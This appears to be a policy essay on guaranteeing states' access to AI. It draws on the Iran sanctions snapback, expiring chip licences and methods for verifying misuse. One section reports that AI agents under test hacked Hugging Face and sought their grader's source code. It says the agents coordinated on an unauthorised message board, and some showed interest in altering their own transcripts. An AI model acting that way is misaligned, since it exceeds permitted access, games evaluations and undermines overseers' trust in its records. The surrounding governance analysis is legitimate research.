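In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, governments deliberately reversed the default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. The United States and its European partners wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. But China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, and Russia or China might have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

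The details are in Resolution 2231, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted one, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the two sides had resolved the issue.

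The resolution also protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, if those contracts were consistent with the deal. A cutoff of AI access could similarly exempt services already running, so that a benefits office could keep its system while the government lost the right to start new projects.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for talks, but it was defeated by the same margin. The sanctions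 returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

The default decided the result. A Council resolution passes with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes it. If restoring sanctions had instead required a resolution, the nine states that voted against relief could have supplied the votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Iran would then have stayed free of UN sanctions, even though every government held the same views.

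Russia, China and Iran say the process was invalid. Russia argued that the three European states had themselves violated the deal and the resolution. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which abandoned the deal in 2018 and resumed pressuring Iran with its own sanctions. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a state in the deal. Britain has the better argument on the text, because the resolution only encourages the parties to try the deal's own dispute procedures first, and does not expressly bar complaints from a state that has broken its own promises. At the second vote, Russia's representative declared, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive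 Plan of Action* (2025).

An earlier attempt had failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to complain. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal, tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, and the Council took no action. Even with an automatic procedure, someone must decide whether a complaint is valid enough to trigger it. The parties to an access guarantee should agree beforehand whether a provider that has itself broken the agreement, perhaps by wrongly cutting off access, can still file a complaint.

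The sanctions returned without a vote, but the Council deadlocked again over enforcing them. They included a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the Council appoints the panel's members by consensus and for a year could not agree on any, so the sanctions have gone without these monitors. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members supported. Russia maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

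### Whom inaction favours

The table compares what happens in each procedure if the people who should decide do not, or cannot agree.

| Procedure | Result of inaction or deadlock | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Article XII | Nuclear assistance continues | The accused |
| IAEA fuel bank, while a safeguards issue is before the Board | The state cannot draw fuel | The accuser |
| WTO retaliation, as designed | The complaining state may retaliate | The accuser |
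| WTO retaliation, if the loser has appealed since December 2019 | The complaining state gets no permission | The accused |
| Snapback, return of sanctions | Sanctions return after 30 days | The accuser |
| Snapback, appointment of monitors | The panel has no members | The accused |

Even when the deciding body is neutral, whom an access guarantee protects depends partly on what happens if that body deadlocks. Two guarantees could use the same judges and standard of proof, yet one could leave a suspected recipient connected during a deadlock while the other cut it off. The side that benefits from the default outcome also has a reason to cause a deadlock by withholding votes or blocking appointments.

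Weighing *W* against *M* suggests different defaults for different uses. A hospital should keep its access, because *W* is large and *M* is probably small. Access to a model's most dangerous cyber capabilities might stop, because losing them for a few weeks would usually do less harm than a few weeks of attacks.

### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty goes further than the snapback because it requires no decision unless somebody wants to stop it. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might bind itself not to launch a devastating first strike with powerful AI. One speculative option is a mechanism that would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems or weapons, if credible evidence showed that the United States had attacked. They treat the snapback as a partial precedent because a notification starts a penalty that then takes effect automatically.

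They are unsure whether anyone should be able to halt such a penalty by a vote. If a vote can stop it, a state that has grown very powerful may escape it, for instance by pressuring the voters. Without a vote, the mechanism is less flexible and may allow "disastrous false positives". The larger the penalty, the more certain the state would want to be that an adversary could not fake the evidence.

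An access guarantee would face the same problem. A recipient with influential friends could cheat and rely on them to halt the penalty. But if nobody could halt it, a rival might break into an innocent recipient's network and run a forbidden task there to get the recipient's AI cut off. Ordinary false alarms would add up too, as they would with permanent punishment.

An automatic suspension for a fixed term, as in the cartel example, could limit both dangers. It would end unless the neutral body voted to extend it, so the recipient would bear the risk of a mistake for the first few days and the provider would bear the risk of a deadlock after that. Patell and Guest also mention locking assets for a fixed period instead of destroying them, which would make a false alarm easier to reverse.

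### Delay, vetoes and secret evidence

Providers have good reason to think a neutral body would act too late. The attackers who used Claude in 2025 needed only hours to copy and sort a database, and even the snapback takes 30 days. A short interim suspension would let the provider act at once and justify the decision afterwards.

Suppose a provider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a recipient is misusing its AI, and that the misuse would cause harm of 5 a day. If access were suspended, an innocent recipient could manage with backups for ten days, losing 1 a day, but would then lose 10 a day. During the first ten days, a suspension prevents expected harm of 1.5 a day (0.3 × 5) and causes expected harm of 0.7 a day (0.7 × 1), so it is worthwhile. From the eleventh day it would cause expected harm of 7 a day (0.7 × 10), so it should end unless further evidence has raised the probability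 of misuse above two-thirds.

Under a ten-day limit, the suspension of June 2026 would have ended on 22 June unless a neutral body had extended it. Fable 5 did not return to users worldwide until 1 July. But the limit would have little effect if a provider could start a new suspension the next day. An agreement could require new evidence for each suspension. It could also make the provider pay for the recipient's losses if the complaint failed, which would give the provider a reason to take *W* seriously.

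Vetoes would still be a problem with interim suspensions, because a guilty recipient with enough allies on the body would regain access after ten days. Independent judges who decided by simple majority would be harder to block than governments with vetoes, though the empty Appellate Body shows that a government can also block the appointment of judges. If judges stayed in office until they were replaced, blocking appointments would not leave the body empty.

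Secret evidence is harder to deal with. A provider may have learned of the misuse from a spy or an intercepted message, and showing this evidence to the recipient could expose the source. Some national courts let a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. A neutral body could do the same, but the recipient would have to trust a lawyer who could not tell it everything. A suspension gives the provider time to find evidence it can share, though logs and other records may not prove misuse in time.

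A provider might also refuse to let outsiders review its security decisions. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke trade rules, rejecting the argument that national security justified them. The United States said the WTO had no authority to judge its security needs, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The US government also cited national security for the suspension of Fable 5, so it might well respond the same way to an unwelcome ruling on AI access.

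### Fixed criteria against capture

Recipients may fear that powerful states would control the neutral body. The IAEA's Statute reserves Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and for the most advanced member of any region not represented among those ten. Most other members must compete for elected seats. An AI body built on this model would give permanent influence to the states most likely to be providers.

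Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, though other powerful states might join later. They argue that this reflects where power already lies and that a small group can adapt the agreement more easily. Both are reasonable aims for a treaty meant to halt dangerous AI development quickly. But if the council also ruled on access, it would not be neutral in the sense used here, because the main providers would be judging their own customers.

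Fixed criteria leave a neutral body less room for favouritism. The parties would agree in advance what counts as misuse and what evidence is enough, and an official would check whether a case met the conditions. Nuclear fuel banks have formal eligibility criteria and leave the final decision to the IAEA's Director General. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, presents this as a feature that later schemes could copy. Under another proposal, set out in an IAEA document, governments would commit in advance to let their companies provide backup fuel once a political disruption met agreed criteria. An AI provider's government could similarly promise not to block a substitute supplier after a wrongful cutoff.

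Clear criteria can also let a guilty state qualify. Goldschmidt gives the example of a state whose hidden nuclear material is found by inspectors and placed under safeguards. The agency can then truthfully report that the state has not diverted any *declared* material, even if questions about the hidden programme remain. Unless someone has raised those questions with the Board in a specific report, the state could still qualify for fuel. Goldschmidt wanted the agency also to confirm that it had no indication of undeclared material or activities. An AI agreement would need a similar test for models trained in secret, since a recipient could have perfect usage logs for the AI it rents while training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. But officials applying that test would have to judge incomplete evidence, which would restore some of the discretion that fixed criteria were meant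 to remove.

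## The case for licences that expire unless renewed

A provider can control access with a switch that somebody must press to end it, or with a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. If nobody acts, perhaps because the provider's government cannot decide what to do about a recipient suspected of misuse, access continues under the switch but ends when the licence expires.

For chips in the recipient's own country, a licence is also harder to evade than a switch that sends the chip a signal to stop. The owner can block that signal, for instance by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore call refusing renewal the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

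A licence also deals better with missing chips. The provider only has to stop renewing a missing chip's licence, whereas with a switch it has to discover that the chip is missing and then find a way to reach it. Aarne and Petrie add that this could reduce suspicion between states. If a government really has lost some chips, it could prove that nobody is issuing licences for them, and other states would have less reason to fear a secret data centre.

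The weakness of an expiring licence is that access can end even if nobody wants it to. If the company that signs the renewals went bankrupt or lost its signing key, every chip that depended on those renewals would eventually stop working.

### Treaties with an end date

States often put end dates on treaties because they cannot tell how an agreement will turn out. Koremenos, a political scientist, modelled this choice in 2001. If two states sign a permanent agreement and one gets most of the benefit, the other may want to leave. If they sign for a limited period instead, they can see how the agreement works and renegotiate when it ends. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so a limited term makes most sense when the states are very uncertain at the start and expect to learn from experience.

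One of Koremenos's examples is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect them. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

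The parties to an AI access guarantee would face at least as much uncertainty, since nobody knows what a model supplied five years from now will be able to do. A five-year guarantee would let the provider reconsider a promise that had become too dangerous and the recipient reconsider limits that had become too burdensome. But a recipient that had given up its own AI programme in the meantime would negotiate the second term from a weaker position.

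A treaty can last longer than the licences issued under it. A ten-year treaty could oblige the provider to issue a new licence every month unless the recipient broke the rules. The recipient would have a legal claim to access for ten years, but the provider would still be technically able to end that access within a month by withholding the next licence.

### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version of this technology, called offline licensing. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can email the chip's identity number to a regulator and load the file the regulator sends back. Under an access guarantee, the provider or a neutral body could take the regulator's place.

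Each licence is a small file that names one chip and states how many clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor, it may use. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, contains a matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot create one. The chip then works through four steps:

1. When it starts up, or when it has used its last allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence.
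2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used before. The serial number stops the owner from using one licence twice.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter. If there is no valid licence, the chip does no computing until one arrives.
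4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days of continuous work. A 30-day licence for the same chip would have to allow about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles.

The hardware limits how short a licence can be. A chip could securely record used licences by burning tiny one-time fuses, but it might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 60 fuses would be enough for about five years of monthly licences or 14 months of weekly ones. In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever was left of its current licence.

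### How long access lasts after renewals stop

A recipient would want to hold future licences in reserve, so that a late renewal did not shut down its hospitals. Suppose each licence lasts *T* days and the recipient always holds *k* unused licences besides the one in use. When renewals stop, the current licence has between 0 and *T* days left, and the reserve adds *kT* days. Access therefore continues for *kT* to (*k* + 1)*T* days. With *T* = 30 and *k* = 5, that is 150 to 180 days.

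An innocent recipient is guaranteed at least 150 days to contest the decision or find another supplier, but a guilty one can continue its misuse for the same 150 days, and perhaps for 180. No choice of *T* and *k* can guarantee notice to an innocent recipient without giving a guilty one as much time for misuse, because the remaining licences work equally well for both.

| Length of each licence (*T*) | Licences in reserve (*k*) | Shortest time before access ends | Longest time before access ends |
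|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | None | 30 days |
| 7 days | 2 | 14 days | 21 days |
| 90 days | 1 | 90 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 5 | 150 days | 180 days |
| 10 days | 17 | 170 days | 180 days |

The choice of *T* does affect how efficiently the two sides share the risk. In each of the last three rows, the provider has to tolerate up to 180 days of misuse, but the recipient's assured notice ranges from 90 to 170 days. The maximum period of misuse always exceeds the assured notice by *T*, so short licences with a large reserve give the recipient more certainty for the same risk to the provider, but they require more frequent renewals.

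Petrie treats a reserve as a loophole, because a chip owner could save up licences and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could prevent this by requiring proof that a chip had used its old licences before it received more. In another version of the design, the chip generates a random number for each request and accepts only a reply that matches it. A recipient could not store such replies in advance, so *k* would be zero and its access might end on the day renewals stopped.

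Foreign users lost Fable 5 for 19 days during the suspension of June 2026. If they had held encrypted copies on licensed chips, a reserve of one 30-day licence would have kept the model running throughout. But the attackers who used Claude in 2025 worked on a timescale of hours, so even a one-week licence with no reserve could have left them enough time for an attack.

These figures assume that licences expire by the calendar, or that the chips run all the time. Petrie's licences instead run down only with use, so a recipient could stretch them by running only some of its chips. If it had 1,000 chips, each with 150 days of licences left, it could run 100 at a time for 1,500 days. That would help a hospital system survive a wrongful cutoff, but it would also help a hacking operation that needed only a few chips. A large training run would gain less, because it needs many chips at once. Designers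 could prevent this stretching by adding an expiry date to each licence, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

### Automatic renewal

Renewals also give the provider regular opportunities to apply pressure. A provider that wants a concession can delay the paperwork, which is less visible and less hostile than switching off access. One remedy is to make renewal automatic.

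Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI training worldwide, and see offline licences as one way to build this "pause button". Renewal could normally be automatic, but an authority could deny it if, for example, somebody had moved a chip to a prohibited country, the chip had links to a banned user, or new export controls applied to it. The export-control ground would permit wrongful cutoffs like the one in June 2026.

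An access guarantee could allow fewer exceptions, with every licence renewing automatically unless a neutral body found misuse or breach. If the body could not agree, renewals would continue rather than stop. Once the body objected, the recipient would still have its current licence and *k* more in reserve, each lasting *T* days, so its access would last another *kT* to (*k* + 1)*T* days. If the body took 60 days to rule, a guilty recipient with five 30-day licences in reserve would keep its access for 210 to 240 days after the complaint.

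Renewals could instead stop as soon as the provider complained, and the recipient would rely on its reserve of licences during the hearing. If the body cleared the recipient within 150 days, its services would continue uninterrupted. If it found against the recipient on day 60, access would end 90 to 120 days later. But if the body was still deadlocked after 180 days, the recipient would have lost its access without any finding against it. A provider could also use up the reserve with repeated complaints, unless the agreement required it to replace the used licences whenever a complaint failed.

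Even automatic renewals need somebody to hold the signing key. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each one, so that a thief with only one key could not forge a licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no single state could disable anyone's chips.

Suppose each of three signers has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing a monthly renewal. If all three must sign, the chance that at least one renewal fails in a year is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.98^36). If one signature is enough, that chance is about one in 10,000. A reserve makes the stricter rule more workable because the signers can correct a missed month before anything stops. The looser rule lets one friendly state keep renewing the licence of a recipient that has misused its access.

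Aarne and Petrie see another danger with rules built into chips, which might expire after, say, three months unless the participating states approve an update. If every state had to approve, one that had secretly removed the limits from its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of states extend the old rules during a disagreement. But if two signatures out of three were enough, any two states could still threaten the third by refusing to sign.

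### Work that never needs a licence

A lapsed licence does not have to stop a chip completely. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset", which limits what a device can do once its licence expires. It could allow any computing on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as specific tasks the authorities had approved in advance, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

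If the authorities approved enough common models in this way, most chips used only to run AI might never need a licence. Their owners would apply for one only to develop models or do other general computing. Under an access guarantee, a cutoff could stop a government from training a new model while letting its hospitals keep running approved ones.

Access under the baseline would be irrevocable, so an approved model that later proved dangerous would keep running. The designers also could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because it would be hard to force owners to install the correction. Aarne and Petrie expect the whole feature to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

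### What exists in late 2026

Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Many computers also check at start-up that their firmware carries a genuine signature. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 chip has the main security features needed for offline licensing, and estimated in 2024 that a firmware version of such licensing could be ready within a year.

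In September 2025, offline licensing for AI chips was still a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues rated the firmware version easy to introduce but poorly protected against tampering. The stronger alternative, a sealed device with a second processor that supervises the AI chip, needed several more years of research. O'Gara and colleagues list basic unsettled engineering questions, including what a chip should count, how much each licence should allow, and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

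In the United States, one lawmaker has proposed something close to a hardware licence. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May. That bill focused on tracking and would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

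A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement, that within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them. The requirement covers detecting smuggled chips but not disabling them. Periodic inspections would count as a chip security mechanism, so the Commerce Department could choose them instead of any change to the chips.

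Tracking could still become a form of licensing. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that go into a restricted mode unless they can confirm their location by contacting a trusted server. Whoever ran the server could effectively shut down a chip by not replying to it.

The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that lawmakers expected to release the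 defence bill within days. Another of the three chip bills would stop Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Foster said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

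Nvidia objects to remote disablement on security grounds. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors in its chips, the company said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Expiring licences partly answer this objection because they work without a stop command that a hacker could forge. But an attacker who disabled the renewal service for long enough could still stop every chip that ran out of licences. A reserve of licences would give the operators time to repair the service.

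### A recipient that breaks the lock

A state that has the chips in its own buildings may find a way to run them without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues explain that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets from attackers. With a licence, the user may be the attacker, and can work on the chip in private for as long as it likes. The hardest opponent to guard against is one that will spend heavily and does not mind being found out, such as a government that has openly left the agreement.

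Petrie concedes that a firmware licence is vulnerable to physical attack, but thinks repeating such an attack reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult and expensive. If so, the licence would work better against a large training run than against misuse that needs only a few chips.

A sealed enclosure would offer more protection by erasing the chip's secret keys or permanently disabling the chip when it detects tampering. But O'Gara and colleagues expect some false alarms, which would create a new kind of wrongful cutoff. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years on average, a recipient with 10,000 chips would have almost three a day. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the recipient would lose about a tenth of its chips in the first year.

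Defenders of licences can reply that if a recipient broke the lock, the provider could still withhold repairs, firmware updates, new models and replacement chips. If a fifth of the recipient's remaining chips failed or became useless each year, only about half would be left after three years (0.8^3). To avoid these losses, the recipient would have to hide its tampering from inspectors for as long as it relied on the provider.

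These losses could deter a state that depends on foreign chips and expects to need them for many years. They would matter much less to a state that could make its own chips, or that wanted the AI for a single attack. Once such a state had broken the lock, the provider would have no more control over the chips than over ordinary ones it had already delivered.

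## Whether misuse can be proved before the harm is done

Graduated sanctions, neutral rulings and expiring licences all depend on somebody noticing misuse, tracing it to the recipient's government rather than a criminal or a thief, proving it to people who may not trust the accuser, and doing all this while there is still harm to prevent. If each of these four tasks had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a similar standard for AI treaties, under which cheating should be very likely to come to light and warning should come before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from it.

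### What each form of access reveals

The table gives rough judgements of what an outside party can observe without spies or informants.

| Form of access | What an outside party can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Every request and answer, unless the provider has promised not to look | Who is really behind an account; what the user does with the answers |
| Remote computing power | The customer, the number of chips, the hours and the network traffic | The content of the work, if the customer encrypts it or the contract protects it |
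| Chips in the recipient's country | Sales records, and satellite images of large data centres | What the chips compute, unless inspectors may check |
| Encrypted weights on controlled hardware | Whatever the designers made the device report, such as hours of use | Requests and answers, unless the device records them |
| Plain weights in the recipient's own facilities | Almost nothing | Nearly all use of the model |

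Even a provider with full logs sees only part of some violations. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes "adversarial distillation", in which a developer sends prompts to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. The provider could notice an odd pattern of prompts, but the training would happen on machines it cannot monitor.

### Tracing an attack to a government

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face could tell from those records what the agents did to its systems, but the agents' reasons were in OpenAI's records.

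METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate an attack by AI agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking the source code of the program grading their test, or information about it. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

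Suppose a recipient's defence ministry had been running those agents and they had broken into a hospital in a neighbouring country. The neighbour would have seen an attack from government computers and might reasonably have blamed the government. Only the ministry's transcripts could have cleared the government, and the ministry might have refused to share them. Transcripts can also be unreliable, since at least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering theirs. They should therefore be stored on a system the agents can't access.

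An access guarantee could make attribution easier by requiring recipients to secure their accounts and to stop any misuse once the provider reports it. The provider would then have to prove only that the misuse came through the recipient's access and continued after a warning. That would be a fair basis for lowering usage limits but a harsh one for ending access, because a poor government may be unable to keep criminals out of its accounts.

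### Checking for a large training run

Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time, which makes it easier to check than most uses of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a state could show that a data centre is not being used for a forbidden training run. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator keeps a register of what the chips do, and a verifier re-runs some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

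For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier's checks account for 97 per cent of them, 216,000 are unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 5 million could not fit into one month's unexplained hours, but an operator that hid the same share every month would have enough in just under two years. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unexplained hours across all sites.

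Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast data can travel. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips used to answer questions send out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. This would need small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that does not need chips both sides trust. Taps on the network cables record the data, and the operator commits to those records before learning which ones the verifier will examine. The verifier examines the selected records on machines with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to collect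 this kind of raw evidence.

A cheating operator might blame any mismatch on the small variations that AI chips seem to produce from one run to the next. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) weakens that excuse for runs of a finished model by showing in experiments that current software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the relevant settings. But *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the MIRI proposal, says many pieces still need extensive work.

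None of these checks covers chips that inspectors do not know about. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network built to get around its proposed limits would need tens of thousands of sites, and that a technician visiting one of them might report the network. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site and would protect whistleblowers, which the nuclear safeguards system does not do.

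The draft treaty also forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. AMC Insights (2026) found ten such clauses in its collection of treaties, all in agreements between two states, so including one in an access guarantee with many members would be new.

### Checking what a model is used for

Misuse can be much smaller than a training run, which makes it harder to catch with random checks. Hiding a training run might require hundreds of false records, whereas hiding a dangerous question about a pathogen might require one. Suppose a verifier checks a random 1 per cent of a data centre's records. An operator that falsified 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99^300), but one that falsified three would have only about a 3 per cent chance.

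Some new methods can prove which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, describes running the model in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware issues a certificate that a third party can check. The survey estimates that providers could offer this within two or three years if a regulator required it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a mathematical proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the proof detects a substitute model only if it behaves very differently from the original.

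Such certificates would make it harder for a provider to invent an answer and attribute it to the recipient's model, but they don't show the purpose of a request. To tell a security test from an attack, a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for, what the target was and whether its owner had agreed.

Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all use of a model is difficult because the verifier has to know about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and watch that data centre closely. Encrypted weights on controlled hardware could work this way. Once a recipient has unencrypted weights, a verifier can no longer be sure it has found every copy.

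*Treaty-Following AI* proposes relying less on monitoring by building AI agents that follow a state's instructions unless this would break a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse before any harm was done, whereas an inquiry might reach its finding too late. If the model ran on controlled hardware, a certificate could confirm that the recipient was still using the agreed version, but a recipient with direct access to the weights could train the restriction away.

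In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are less hopeful about agreements to share resources such as chips, and expect the risk of misuse to remain the main obstacle. States can make such agreements now if the sender will tolerate that risk. On their account, inspectors may learn to detect secret training well before they can tell how a recipient uses the AI it was given.

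### Why recipients resist monitoring

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI monitoring will face the same conflict between assurance and secrecy as inspections for a nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were needed, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

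A recipient's logs could be even more revealing than a test site. A health ministry's requests may contain patients' records, and a defence ministry's may describe flaws in its own networks, which the provider's intelligence services could exploit. Daley points out that even summaries of chip use may reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, and that better AI may later extract more from stored data. A worried state will therefore share less, so the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, which worries the first state more.

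Privacy-preserving checks are designed to answer one question without exposing the underlying data. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that a sealed processor protects a single user from the machine's owner, but that this is not enough when two users distrust each other. The solution it describes comes from a puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both users first read and approve the code that the sealed processor will run.

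Under an access guarantee, the approved program could search a recipient's logs for forbidden requests and report only "yes" or "no". The provider would never see the logs, and the recipient could not substitute a more lenient program. But twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify one possibility out of about a million (2^20), so the agreement would have to limit the number of questions. The program would also miss anything the recipient left out of the logs. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined state.

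If the program reported only "yes", the recipient could not answer the accusation, because it would not know what the program had found. The program could show the suspicious records to the recipient first, and then to a few agreed inspectors if the recipient contested the finding. This would expose some secrets, but only when there was already a reason to look.

### How many flagged recipients are guilty

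Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent recipients if misuse is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of recipients misuse their access in a year, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent. Out of 1,000 recipients, 20 are guilty and it flags 18 of those. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent ones. The share of flagged recipients that are guilty is

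18/(18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Suppose a second check has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently, and examines only the 67 flagged recipients. It would flag about 16 of the guilty and only two or three of the innocent, so about 87 per cent of those flagged twice would be guilty. But the two checks together would catch 81 per cent of the guilty, compared with 90 per cent for the first check alone.

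The second check helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Two analysts who read the same logs may both mistake a security test for an attack. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 24 innocent recipients would remain, and only 40 per cent of those flagged twice would be guilty. If it repeated all of them, it would clear none of the innocent recipients. A provider's logs and a victim's network records are more likely to be independent, though an impostor using a recipient's account could make that recipient look guilty in both.

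Whether 27 per cent is enough depends on the response. It would justify asking for an explanation or logging more closely. It would also justify a full cutoff if, as in the earlier arithmetic, misuse did nine times as much harm as a wrongful cutoff. But a neutral body that required 90 per cent certainty would not act even after two independent flags. A single flag would meet that standard only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.2 per cent of innocent recipients.

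Requiring a second check only slightly raises the penalty needed to deter misuse. By the earlier formula, deterring a recipient that would gain 10 from misuse takes a penalty of about 11.8 if one flag triggers it, and about 12.4 if two are required. The second check reduces the expected loss to an innocent recipient from about 0.59 a year to 0.03. The case for requiring a second check is therefore strong when the penalty can wait for it.

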